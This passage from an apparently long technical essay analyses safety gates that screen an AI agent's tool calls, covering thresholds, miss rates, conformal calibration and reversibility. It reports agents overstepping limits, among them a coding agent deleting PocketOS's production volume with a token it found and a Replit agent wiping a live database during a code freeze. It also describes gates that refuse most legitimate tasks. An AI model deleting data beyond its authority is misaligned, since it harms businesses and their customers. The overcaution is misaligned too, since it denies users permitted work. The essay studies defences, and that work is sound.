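If half the training examples are unsafe but only 0.1% of calls in use are, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.1% probability that a call is unsafe. To block calls with at least a 0.01% probability of being unsafe, the operator would set the threshold on the raw score at about 0.09. This correction assumes that both safe and unsafe calls in training resemble those in use, which is doubtful for a gate trained on synthetic attacks.

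### One threshold does not fit every call

Elkan also considers costs that vary from case to case, using credit card purchases as an example. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the card company 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a purchase of $x$ dollars, $C_{\text{block}}$ is therefore $20 + 0.02x$ and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is $20 + x$.

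The company should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase if it is above 2%. If each has a 5% chance of fraud, the company should approve the small one and refuse the large one, although both are most likely legitimate.

In the online shop, a 1% chance that the manager did not want an action is likewise a good reason to block the deletion of 4,000 accounts, but not a change to a product description. A gate that applies one threshold to both will block too many edits or allow too many deletions. To do better, it must estimate both how much damage a call could do and how likely the call is to be unauthorized.

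### The price that auto mode's settings imply

Many gates return only "allow" or "block", so their operators cannot set a threshold directly. But an operator who chooses between two such gates still decides, roughly, how much worse it is to miss an unsafe action than to block a safe one. Anthropic's two published sets of error rates for auto mode provide an example.

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are unsafe. Auto mode's full two-stage pipeline would miss 17 of the unsafe calls and falsely block about 400 safe ones. The first stage alone would miss about 7 and falsely block about 8,490. The full pipeline therefore avoids about 8,090 false blocks but misses about 10.4 more unsafe calls, which is about 780 false blocks avoided for each extra miss. An operator who wants to minimize expected harm should prefer the full pipeline only if a miss does less harm than about 780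 false blocks.

If each false block causes one retry, and a retry costs ten cents in computing and delay, 780 false blocks cost $78. That may well be more than the cost of deleting a branch that a programmer can restore in a few minutes, but it is far less than the cost of losing a customer database.

This break-even price depends heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate | Extra misses with the full pipeline, per 100,000 calls | False blocks it avoids | Break-even price of a miss, in false blocks |
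|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 8,019 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 8,092 | 778 |
| 0.01% | 1.04 | 8,099 | about 7,800 |

When unsafe calls are rarer, the first stage alone still blocks about 8,000 more safe calls than the full pipeline but catches fewer additional unsafe ones, so stricter blocking is harder to justify. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks, though, the first stage alone is better at all three base rates.

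The figure of 780 is also rough because the two miss rates come from only 52 actions. The gap between them, 10.4 percentage points, is about five actions. If the second stage had wrongly released three actions instead, the break-even point would be about 1,400 false blocks, and if it had released eight, about 530.

### When a false block costs more than a retry

Agents usually recover from a block. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents under attack through conversation, reports that a gate called Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the data-changing calls it checked. Of the episodes that contained a block, 91.7% still ended in the state the benchmark defines as safe. This is only indirect evidence about false blocks. In the episodes without an attack, Tool-Guard never permanently blocked an action the benchmark lists as authorized, so the agents were mostly recovering from blocks that had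 some justification.

Frequent blocks do more harm than the same number of isolated retries. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran an agent through 949 episodes containing hostile instructions meant to divert it. One gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of all calls, but the share of episodes in which the agent completed the user's task fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. At that rate, the gate also blocks many of the agent's safe alternatives.

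*Parallax* (2026), a proposal for a safer agent architecture, warns that false blocks also erode users' trust and push them to switch the protection off, as overly aggressive antivirus software once did. In the example above, the first stage alone catches about 93 of the 100 unsafe calls, and the full pipeline catches 83. If more than about 11% of users responded to the extra interruptions from the stricter first stage by turning it off, and their agents proposed as many unsafe calls as everyone else's, more unsafe calls would get through overall than with the full pipeline.

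So the harm from a false block includes some risk of future misses. This makes $C_{\text{block}}$ larger than the harm from a retry alone and raises the best threshold. The effect matters when a miss is as bad as 780 false blocks, but it would have to be enormous to justify a 50% threshold for an irreversible deletion.

### How small miss rates add up

An operator cares about the whole period in which an agent runs, and the chance of at least one miss grows with every call. Let $q$ be the base rate, $\beta$ the miss rate and $H$ the number of calls. A single call is both unsafe and missed with probability $q\beta$, so it causes no miss with probability $1 - q\beta$. If the calls are independent, the chance that all $H$ of them pass without a miss is $(1 - q\beta)^H$. Ray gives the resulting formula for the chance of at least one miss:

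$$R = 1 - (1 - q\beta)^H.$$

If 0.1% of calls are unsafe and auto mode misses 17% of those, the chance $R$ that at least one unsafe call gets through in 10,000 calls is about 82%. An agent that makes 200 calls a day would reach 10,000 in 50 days. $R$ would pass 50% after about 4,100 calls, or three weeks.

The first stage alone, with its 6.6% miss rate, would reduce the 82% to 48%. To reduce it to 1% over the same 10,000 calls, the gate would need a miss rate of about 0.1%, 170 times lower than the full pipeline's.

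Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that misunderstands the manager's request may repeat the same mistake many times, and a gate that allows the first call will probably allow the rest. If misses always came in groups of five, the chance of at least one group in 10,000 calls would be about 29% instead of 82%, but each incident would involve five unsafe actions. The expected number of misses, $H q \beta$, would still be 1.7, because expected values add whether or not the calls are independent.

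The gate can also change the agent's later calls. In another of Ray's experiments, an agent attempted the same 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. A second, more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running. The base rate and miss rate measured without a gate therefore may not hold once a gate changes what the agent does.

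Repetition mostly helps a tester, who needs only one of the requests that would expose a bug to get through the filter. If the filter wrongly skips 10% of such requests and EvoMaster generates three of them, the chance of losing all three is 0.1% if the skips are independent. The true figure is higher because the filter tends to skip similar requests together. An operator, by contrast, needs the gate to stop every unsafe action that matters.

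### What one deletion cost PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS shows how much damage a single unsafe call can do. It happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent found that its credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. It used a token it had found, which Crane had created to manage web domains without knowing that it also permitted deletions.

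Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, and the most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. After PocketOS restored the old backup, its newest customers had no accounts in the database, but the payment system was still billing them.

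Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups on the Sunday. The recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in contact with Crane, according to Leib (2026) in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The final loss was therefore much smaller than Crane's first account suggested. But recovering the database did not undo the disruption at the rental counters, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible.

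The protections Crane describes were rules written into the agent's instructions and guardrails that Cursor advertises, so this case doesn't show how often a learned gate would miss such a call. But the call would have been hard to judge, because it named the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the agent was supposed to be working on a test copy. A gate given only the command and the task might have classified the call as low-risk.

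Another company had lost live data this way before PocketOS did. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, documented the loss on social media.

### Losses without a reset or a fixed ceiling

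A tester can reset the test copy at any time, but PocketOS had to depend on another company's backups and did not know for two days whether they would work. Some harms cannot be undone with a backup, such as the shop's agent emailing the customer list to a stranger.

A missed unsafe action can also harm people who had no part in the decision to use an agent, whereas a wrongly skipped test mostly inconveniences the team that chose the filter. PocketOS's outage affected rental businesses and their customers. An operator may leave their losses out when estimating $C_{\text{miss}}$, but those losses belong there whether or not the operator has to pay for them.

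A wasted test run can cost no more than the resources it uses, so the average cost of past runs is a good guide to the cost of the next one, but the cost of a missed unsafe action has no such limit. Suppose 99 in 100 misses each cost as much as 100 retries, and the other one costs as much as a million. The average is then about 10,100 retries. A company that had seen 50 misses would have a 61% chance of having seen only the cheaper kind, in which case it would underestimate the average by a factor of about 100.

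The unsafe actions that a filter misses may also be more harmful than the average unsafe action. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a gate that sorts an agent's plans into four classes: allow, revise, ask for confirmation, or block. On 128 synthetic plans, it missed 6 of the 103 unsafe ones (5.8%). All six should have been blocked, and the gate handled every plan in the two milder classes correctly. According to the paper, the six plans gave few outward signs of danger. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show how a low overall miss rate can hide a higher one for the most harmful actions.

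### A skipped test can also do serious harm

A bug that testers fail to find can do as much damage as a deleted database. GURI, for example, processes data that doctors, researchers and health authorities use, and Isaku and colleagues warn that incorrect statistics could influence their decisions. A bug in a medical rule could also go unnoticed for years.

A missed deletion does its damage immediately, but a wrong skip leads to such harm only if several other things also go wrong. The skipped request must be one that would have exposed a serious bug. Every similar request, every other test and every reviewer must also miss the bug, and it must then do damage before anyone corrects it. If one in 1,000 wrongly skipped requests would have exposed a serious bug, and the other checks miss that bug one time in ten, the expected damage from a wrong skip is one ten-thousandth of the damage the bug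 would do. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would make the expected damage much smaller than the damage from the bug itself.

The argument is weaker where few other checks exist. A filter that always discards the same kind of request could hide a bug from every automated test, and a bug in software that controls a medical device or a spacecraft may be impossible to correct later. In such cases, wrongly skipping a request may do as much harm as missing an unsafe action, so the tester should run the doubtful requests too.

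### Urgent repairs

A false block can also do more harm than the action it stops. Suppose a bug in the online shop charges customers twice, and an agent proposes to switch off the checkout. A gate might well block this because closing a live shop's checkout looks like sabotage. The shop then keeps double-charging customers while the agent looks for an alternative.

*SentryBench* (2026) tests agents for public-safety work with attacks, urgent scenarios in which the agent must act, and ambiguous ones in which it must not overreact. Each scenario has one penalty for missing a real emergency and another for taking an unwarranted action. An agent that refused everything would resist the attacks but would incur the first penalty in every real emergency.

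Elkan's rule applies unchanged to such cases. If wrongly blocking the shutdown would do as much harm as wrongly allowing it, the threshold returns to 50%. If it would do ten times as much harm, the gate should block only when it estimates a probability above 91% that the action is unsafe. In practice, emergencies are hard for the gate to recognize, because both attackers and confused agents can describe ordinary work as urgent. Where a person can decide within minutes, the gate can pass the decision to them, and a false block then causes only a short delay.

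### Reversible actions

Many production actions are easy to undo, and missing an unsafe one of this kind does much less harm. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. If the PocketOS agent made the same API call today, PocketOS could probably undo the deletion itself within minutes of noticing it.

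Reversibility is a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026) took 979 plans that its own gate had approved and graded each by its least reversible step. In 38% of them, every step had an exact inverse. Another 30% had an intermediate grade, and in the remaining 32%, at least one step could only be compensated for, as when a shop gives a customer a voucher after cancelling an order by mistake. All these plans had already passed a test of reversibility, so the full set of plans that agents propose is probably less reversible overall.

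An undo also works only if someone notices the mistake in time. A 48-hour window would have been enough for PocketOS, whose system stopped working immediately. It would not help the shop's customer who discovers a year later that their warranty record is gone. Even a prompt undo does not recover orders lost during an outage or retract messages customers have already read.

### Comparison with a tired reviewer

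The harm a missed unsafe action can do may be a reason to use learned gates, because the people they replace miss even more. In Anthropic's test with professional testers, people refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. If an operator's only other option is a tired reviewer, the gate is much better, and the more harm a miss would do, the stronger the reason to switch.

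But this comparison concerns how often the gate and the reviewer err, and a missed deletion does the same damage whoever approved it. Operators also tend to use the time they save to run more agents. At the rates in that test, the reviewer misses about eight times as many dangerous commands as the gate. If removing the approval prompts led to more than eight times as many calls, with the same share of them dangerous, the gate would miss more dangerous commands in total than the tired reviewer.

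An operator who compares the gate only with a tired reviewer may overlook two other options. The operator could ask for approval so rarely that people read each request properly, or not let the agent delete data at all.

### Which actions call for a strict gate

The case for a very low threshold is strongest when an action is hard to undo and can be delayed. The table applies Elkan's rule to four actions that the shop's agent might propose. The costs are invented and measured in ordinary retries.

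| Action | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false block | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a product description | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Delete 4,000 accounts, with a 48-hour undo | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Delete 4,000 accounts, with no undo | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Switch off the checkout during a billing fault | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

A missed unsafe action does more harm than a false block in the first three rows, but only the third has a difference so large that even a slight doubt should stop the action. Payments to outside accounts, messages to customers and the release of confidential data belong in the third row too, because the shop cannot undo them on its own. For the product description, a gate with auto mode's error rates may be adequate.

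The same command can belong in different rows depending on where it runs. A deletion in a test copy does almost no harm, and PocketOS's agent apparently believed it was making one.

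## Whether a low miss rate can be reached and demonstrated

Any gate can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking every call. Before relying on a gate, the operator of a live system needs evidence that it misses very few unsafe calls and still lets the agent work.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

When an operator lowers a gate's threshold, misses fall and false blocks rise. In one of Ray's simulations, scores from the judge (the model that scores each call) follow two bell curves 2.5 standard deviations apart, one for safe calls and one for unsafe calls. This is a good judge, since given one call of each kind, it scores the unsafe one higher 96% of the time. The table shows how many safe calls it has to block to reach a given miss rate, and how many a better judge would have to block if its curves were 3.5 standard deviations apart.

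| Miss rate | False-block rate, curves 2.5 apart | False-block rate, curves 3.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 34% |

If one call in 1,000 is unsafe, an operator would need a miss rate of about 0.1% to have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 calls without a miss. At that miss rate, even the better judge would block a third of all safe calls.

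No rule that uses the same information can avoid this trade-off. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best possible rule is a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood ratio of a call is how common such calls are among unsafe calls, divided by how common they are among safe ones. The test blocks calls from the highest ratio down until the miss rate reaches the target.

Suppose the online shop's gate can only tell which of four kinds a call belongs to.

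| Kind of call | Share of unsafe calls | Share of safe calls | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk deletion | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Single deletion | 25% | 9% | 2.8 |
| Edit | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Read | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

If the gate blocks both kinds of deletion, it misses 15% of unsafe calls and blocks 10% of safe ones. To miss only 6%, it must also block nine in ten edits, and it then blocks 37% of safe calls. Blocking in any other order would be worse. For example, blocking edits before single deletions would stop more safe calls for each unsafe call caught.

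Ray applies this result to gates for agents, which means that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better than the likelihood-ratio test. A gate with new information can do better. Suppose the shop's gate also has data on whether the manager asked for each edit, and that unrequested edits make up 9% of unsafe calls and 5% of safe ones. Blocking the deletions and the unrequested edits then keeps the miss rate at 6% and cuts the false-block rate from 37% to 15%.

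The theorem sets a limit on how well a judge can do with a given input, and a real judge may fall well short of it. A better model can therefore improve on a worse one with the same input, up to that limit.

One of Ray's experiments shows both that a judge needs to know the source of an instruction and that a small model may make little use of it. The experiment uses 123 pairs of identical tool calls, each accompanied by the same instruction. In each pair, one call is authorized because the instruction comes from the user, and the other is unauthorized because it comes from a tool's output. A judge that received only the call could do no better than guess which was which. With the context included, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the pairs correctly 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion managed 56%, and one with 0.5 billion scored every pair as a tie.

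### How many unsafe cases a test needs

Even if a gate has a low miss rate, its operator still has to show this, and only unsafe actions provide evidence about misses. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, or 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%, and even this range assumes that the 52 are a random sample of the unsafe actions that agents attempt.

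The least demanding way to show a low rate is to test the gate on $n$ unsafe cases and find no misses. If the true miss rate were $\beta$, a result this good would occur with probability $(1-\beta)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when $\beta$ is 1%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 cases. A 5% limit takes only 59 cases, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

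Showing that the miss rate is below 1% requires 299 cases with no misses, 473 with one, or 628 with two. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to decide when a simple model can stand in for a complex one. At 90% confidence, its upper limit on the true error rate for 300 cases is 0.8% with no errors, 3.1% with five, and 5.1% with ten.

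A gate also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If 300 unsafe calls come from ten sessions in which an agent kept repeating the same mistake, they are closer to ten independent cases than to 300.

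A gate with a low overall miss rate can also have a high miss rate for one kind of action. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that if a kind of case makes up a share $p$ of the total, an overall limit of $\alpha$ guarantees only a limit of $\alpha/p$ for that kind. If bulk deletions are 5% of the shop's unsafe calls, the gate could miss 20% of them and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. The shop would need 299 unsafe bulk deletions to show that the gate misses fewer than 1% of them.

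### Why real unsafe cases are scarce

If one call in 1,000 is unsafe, the shop would have to collect about 299,000 calls to find 299 unsafe ones. One agent making 200 calls a day would take about four years to produce that many. At ten seconds a call, a person would need about 830 hours to judge them all.

A company that relies on incident reports saves this labour but gets fewer and less representative cases. The cases may also vary so much that a few dozen include only one or two of each kind. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic's incident log includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another where an agent tried to alter a production database. As agents improve, they attempt fewer unsafe actions, which leaves fewer cases to collect.

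Artificial tests can supply enough cases to estimate a miss rate. The 1,053 commands in Anthropic's August comparison with human testers are enough to place auto mode's miss rate between about 9% and 13%, but only for clearly dangerous commands.

Even large artificial tests can have gaps. Rahman and colleagues examined recorded sessions in which hidden instructions tried to change the arguments of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. Most sessions included an attack, but few of the calls contained a password or other credential. The six agent models together supplied only about 91 credential arguments, enough to support a limit of about 3%. A 1% limit would have required about 300.

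### Conformal calibration

If the threshold is simply set to the highest value that keeps the miss rate on the test cases within the target, the filter only just passes on those cases, and sampling error puts its true miss rate above the target about as often as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the equivalent procedure for a general classifier 1,000 times, with a 5% target for the more serious error, and only about half of the resulting classifiers met the target on new data.

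Conformal calibration corrects for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general version, which Ray adapts to gates as follows:

1. Collect $n$ unsafe calls that played no part in training the judge.
2. Have the judge score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a target miss rate $\delta$, multiply it by $n+1$, and round down to a whole number $k$.
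4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, and block every call that scores at least that high. If $k$ is 0, block everything.

With 99 unsafe calls and a 5% target, $k$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. Suppose the agent proposes another unsafe call. The gate misses it only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the other 99, which puts it among the five lowest of all 100. If the new call is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, the chance of a miss is 5%.

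The assumption that every position is equally likely is called exchangeability. It holds if the calibration calls and the new call come from the same source and only chance determines their order. The method does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve or that the judge is accurate. The guarantee also holds if the share of unsafe calls changes, because the method uses only unsafe calls. But the new unsafe calls must resemble the old ones. If the shop calibrates on incidents that people noticed, the guarantee does not cover the kinds that go undetected.

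The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 99 calls and a 5% target, the operator's threshold has a 44% chance of missing more than 5% of unsafe calls. A stricter method from Tong and colleagues limits this chance. To be 95% confident of meeting the same target with the same calls, the operator would use the second-lowest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-lowest. This would usually block more safe calls.

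Operators may care about whole sessions more than single calls. To keep the chance of any miss in a session of $H$ calls below $\delta$, Ray divides $\delta$ by $H$ to get the target for each call. For a 5% limit on sessions of 20 calls, that target is 0.25%, and the calibration set must contain at least 399 unsafe calls.

The alternative is to calibrate on whole sessions, counting a session as a failure if the gate allows any unsafe call in it. This avoids dividing the target by $H$, but a gate can then meet the target without blocking anything. If only 0.5% of sessions contain an unsafe call, a gate that allows every call already keeps the failure rate below 1%.

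### Why 23 judges had to block everything

Ray calibrated 23 judges, from small open models to commercial ones, on items from AgentDojo, which tests agents that encounter hidden instructions while doing office tasks. The safe items were 97 tasks that users might set, and the unsafe ones were 35 goals that attackers might plant. Each judge rated every item from 0 to 100. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other.

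At a 5% target, every judge had to block everything. The cause was the number of unsafe items. Half of 35 is about 17, and 5% of 18 is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. The same limit follows from the general form of the rule. If the gate would miss $m$ of the $n$ calibration calls at some threshold, that threshold is acceptable only if

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next unsafe call being a miss. Even for a perfect judge, with $m = 0$, the left side is at least $1/(n+1)$, which for 17 calls is 1/18, or 5.6%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives the same lower bound for certifying an agent's answers and notes that it does not depend on how good the agent is.

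Nineteen unsafe items in the calibration half would have been enough for a 5% target. A 1% target needs 99, and a 0.1% target needs 999. These counts are about a third of those in the earlier calculation because conformal calibration guarantees only that the average miss rate meets the target.

At a 10% target, 17 items are enough, and the threshold is the lowest score among them. With this threshold, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1.0% of the unsafe items and falsely blocked 78% of the safe ones. A single unsafe item that looks harmless can lower the threshold this far. At a 20% target, the model missed 13.8%, but with so few items the true rate could have been as high as 26%, so this result does not confirm that it met the target.

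The items in this experiment were short instructions, not full tool calls with the history that led to them. An attacker's goal, such as sending somebody an email, can look like an ordinary request when the judge does not know who wrote it. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a gate that receives the whole session would perform.

Results were more encouraging on Ray's smaller set of 60 actual tool calls. At a 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4% of the unsafe calls and falsely blocked only 3% of the safe ones. But the judge could separate safe from unsafe calls almost perfectly in this set, and at a 5% target it too had to block every call.

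More data removes the floor, but there is still a trade-off between misses and false blocks. Ray also tested eight judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. At a target miss rate of 10%, their false-block rates ranged from 32% to 84%.

### How a veto changes the agent's next call

The same gate can be safer with one agent than with another, because some agents try again after a block. Suppose the gate misses 20% of unsafe calls, and two agents each start by proposing one. If the first agent stops when the gate blocks it, harm occurs in 20% of its sessions. If the second responds to a block by proposing one new unsafe call, harm occurs in 36% of its sessions.

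Ray gives a stricter example in which the two agents also behave identically when no gate is running. Each agent proposes two calls, and the first may be unsafe. If the first call runs, the second is always safe. If the gate blocks the first call, one agent's second call is still safe, but the other agent's may be unsafe. One block is therefore enough to prevent harm from the former, while both calls must be blocked to rule out harm from the latter. The operator can't tell the agents apart from the judge's error rates or from any number of sessions logged without a gate, and has to run each agent with the gate in place.

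A gate can sometimes use this feedback to block fewer safe calls for the same rate of unsafe sessions. In another of Ray's models, an agent whose call is blocked gets one more try. The retry is unsafe 60% of the time if the blocked call looked suspicious, but only 2% of the time if it looked harmless. Both kinds of retry receive the same score, so the gate needs a record of what it blocked to tell them apart. To keep unsafe sessions to 5%, a gate with that record must block an average of 0.55 safe calls per session, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and whether the call is a retry, and 1.14 for a gate with a single fixed threshold.

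Ray tested a real agent on AgentDojo's tasks in four simulated workplaces. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of calls. Much of the drop in task completion came from one workplace, involving email, calendars and files, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. That workplace accounted for 560 of the 949 sessions. The gate still blocked 85% of the calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

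Gemma-2-9B did poorly as a gate in these live runs. On the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The attacks that succeeded only with a gate running suggest, but do not prove, that blocking changes what an agent does. Ray treats them as proof, but the runs were not perfectly repeatable. When Ray repeated 389 of the sessions without a gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 38. Ordinary variation between runs may therefore explain some of the attacks that seemed to result from a gate. Running each session several times without a gate would show how much variation to expect.

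The feedback a gate gives the agent also matters. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate trained to allow a plan, refuse it, or send it back with an explanation of which part to change. On average across four agent models, the gate reduced the attack success rate from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised the completion rate for the user's legitimate tasks from 28.5% to 68.6%.

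The researchers also tested the same system with a different judge, TS-Guard. When hidden instructions targeted an agent based on the model Qwen3-32B, the two versions stopped attacks about equally well, with 4.2% succeeding with TS-Guard and 6.1% with the new judge. But the agent completed 0.6% of its tasks with TS-Guard and 61.6% with the new judge. With TS-Guard, the agent refused in 95% of cases, even though most of the user's requests were harmless.

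A test generator that mutates its best requests also works in a closed loop, because skipping a request changes what it generates later. But its requests harm nobody, so the tester can rerun the whole search with and without the filter, as Isaku and colleagues did 30 times for each version of the rules. The shop can do this with an agent only in a test copy of its systems, where the agent may behave differently.

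### When the agent or the system changes

Exchangeability can fail even if nobody changes anything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the later steps of a session depend on what the agent has already done, so they may differ from the steps used for calibration. A gate calibrated mostly on the early calls of a session may have a higher miss rate at the fortieth call.

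New tools, new customers or a new agent model can cause larger shifts. Rahman and colleagues show that the error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If 5% of the shop's unsafe calls are now of a kind that was absent from calibration, a 1% miss rate could rise to about 6%. This bound helps only if the operator knows how large the shift is, and an operator who hasn't noticed the new kind of call won't know.

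In one experiment, Rahman and colleagues gradually made the scores noisier. With a fixed threshold, the share of critical arguments that an attacker had changed and the gate still allowed rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, against a limit of 2%. Repeated recalibration kept it between 0.1% and 0.5%. But these were recorded sessions with known attacks, so the researchers had fresh labels at every stage. A company would have to find and label new unsafe calls for each recalibration.

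A deliberate attacker breaks the assumption altogether, so calibration on ordinary cases does not carry over to adversaries.

If only the gate changes, testing is easier because the operator can run the new version on the old unsafe cases, provided nobody used them to improve it. A new agent model may make different mistakes, in which case the old cases give little evidence of how well the gate would catch them. A company with 17 agents, each making 200 calls a day, would take about three months to produce the 299,000 calls needed to test for a 1% miss rate. If it switched to a new model every quarter, it would finish each test at about the time it retired the model.

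## Which safeguards make a filter's misses tolerable

An operator who cannot show that a gate misses very few unsafe calls can still reduce the harm each miss does. Testers tolerate a filter's mistakes because they can reset the system, their requests reach no real users, and a bad request wastes only computing time. A live system has none of these protections by default, but its operator can add a partial version of each.

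### Undoing an action after it runs

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, comes closest to a tester's reset. The system hides a deleted record at once but destroys it only after a set time. *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how Google protects users' data, gives 15 to 60 days as common delays. Google sees little reason to wait longer, since most problems come to light within 60 days. In Google's experience, the most devastating sudden losses came from programmers who wrote deletion code, especially for large batches, in a system they did not know well. An agent that deletes 4,000 customer records through an unfamiliar API is in a similar position. Google recommends building the delay into the storage interface, where new code cannot easily bypass it.

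Backups can recover data after the delay ends, unless the same action destroys them. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a storage volume deletes all of its backups. PocketOS was fortunate that Railway held separate disaster copies. Another customer, denseflux, reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that Railway's own agent had wiped a database with no backups. Railway replied that it could not restore data lost through users' actions, including those its agent took on their behalf.

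Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good data. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, simulated an agent editing a file and someone else then editing another paragraph of it. Restoring the whole file erased both edits, while a merge removed only the agent's. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. If the online shop restored last night's database to recover deleted customer records, it would lose today's orders.

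Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by what it takes to undo them. The examples here are from the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | List customers |
| Restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Edit an unpublished product description |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Book a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
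| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended work | Change who can access the customer database |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Email the customer list to a stranger |

A call counts as restorable only if the system has saved the full earlier state, whoever made the call has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of compensating for a mistaken notification by sending a cancellation message. That message can correct a false belief, but it can't undo the disclosure if the notification sent a customer's address to a stranger.

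Some actions destroy the information needed to undo them, so that information must be saved first. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, builds each tool in three parts: one saves what the undo will need, one performs the action and one reverses it. Before a command drops a database, the first part saves the database's structure and rows. The system discards these copies when the agent's session commits its work, so they would not help with a mistake found after that. Emails and payments have no reversing part.

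Reversibility is more useful for deciding which calls need extra protection than as a reason to block every call that lacks a reliable undo. *POLAR* tested roughly that kind of blocking with six agent models in three simulated customer-service settings, and the average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. With Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, the score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

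### Trying an action before it touches real data

Most agents need some access outside their sandbox to do their work. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that an agent can leak a customer database through a network connection its sandbox allows.

A staging copy does not help if the danger lies in the production data. A post-incident review by the software company Atlassian (2022) describes such a failure in April 2022, which did not involve an AI agent. One team asked another to delete an old app from customers' sites but supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The API accepted either kind without warning, and the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

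The test in staging could not reveal the mistake because the identifiers did not exist there. Peer reviewers checked which endpoint the script called, but not what the identifiers referred to. A first production run on 30 sites succeeded because its identifiers dated from before the mix-up. Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had no process for restoring hundreds of sites at once, and some customers waited up to 14 days.

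A dry run on production data, which reports what a request would change without changing anything, might have caught the error. Atlassian's script could have reported that it would delete 883 whole sites, when the team expected it to delete only an app from each.

A dry run shows only the effects that the software can calculate. It may leave out an email that another system sends when an account closes. The data can also change before the real run, so a customer who was inactive during the dry run may have placed an order since.

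### Limiting how much one mistake can damage

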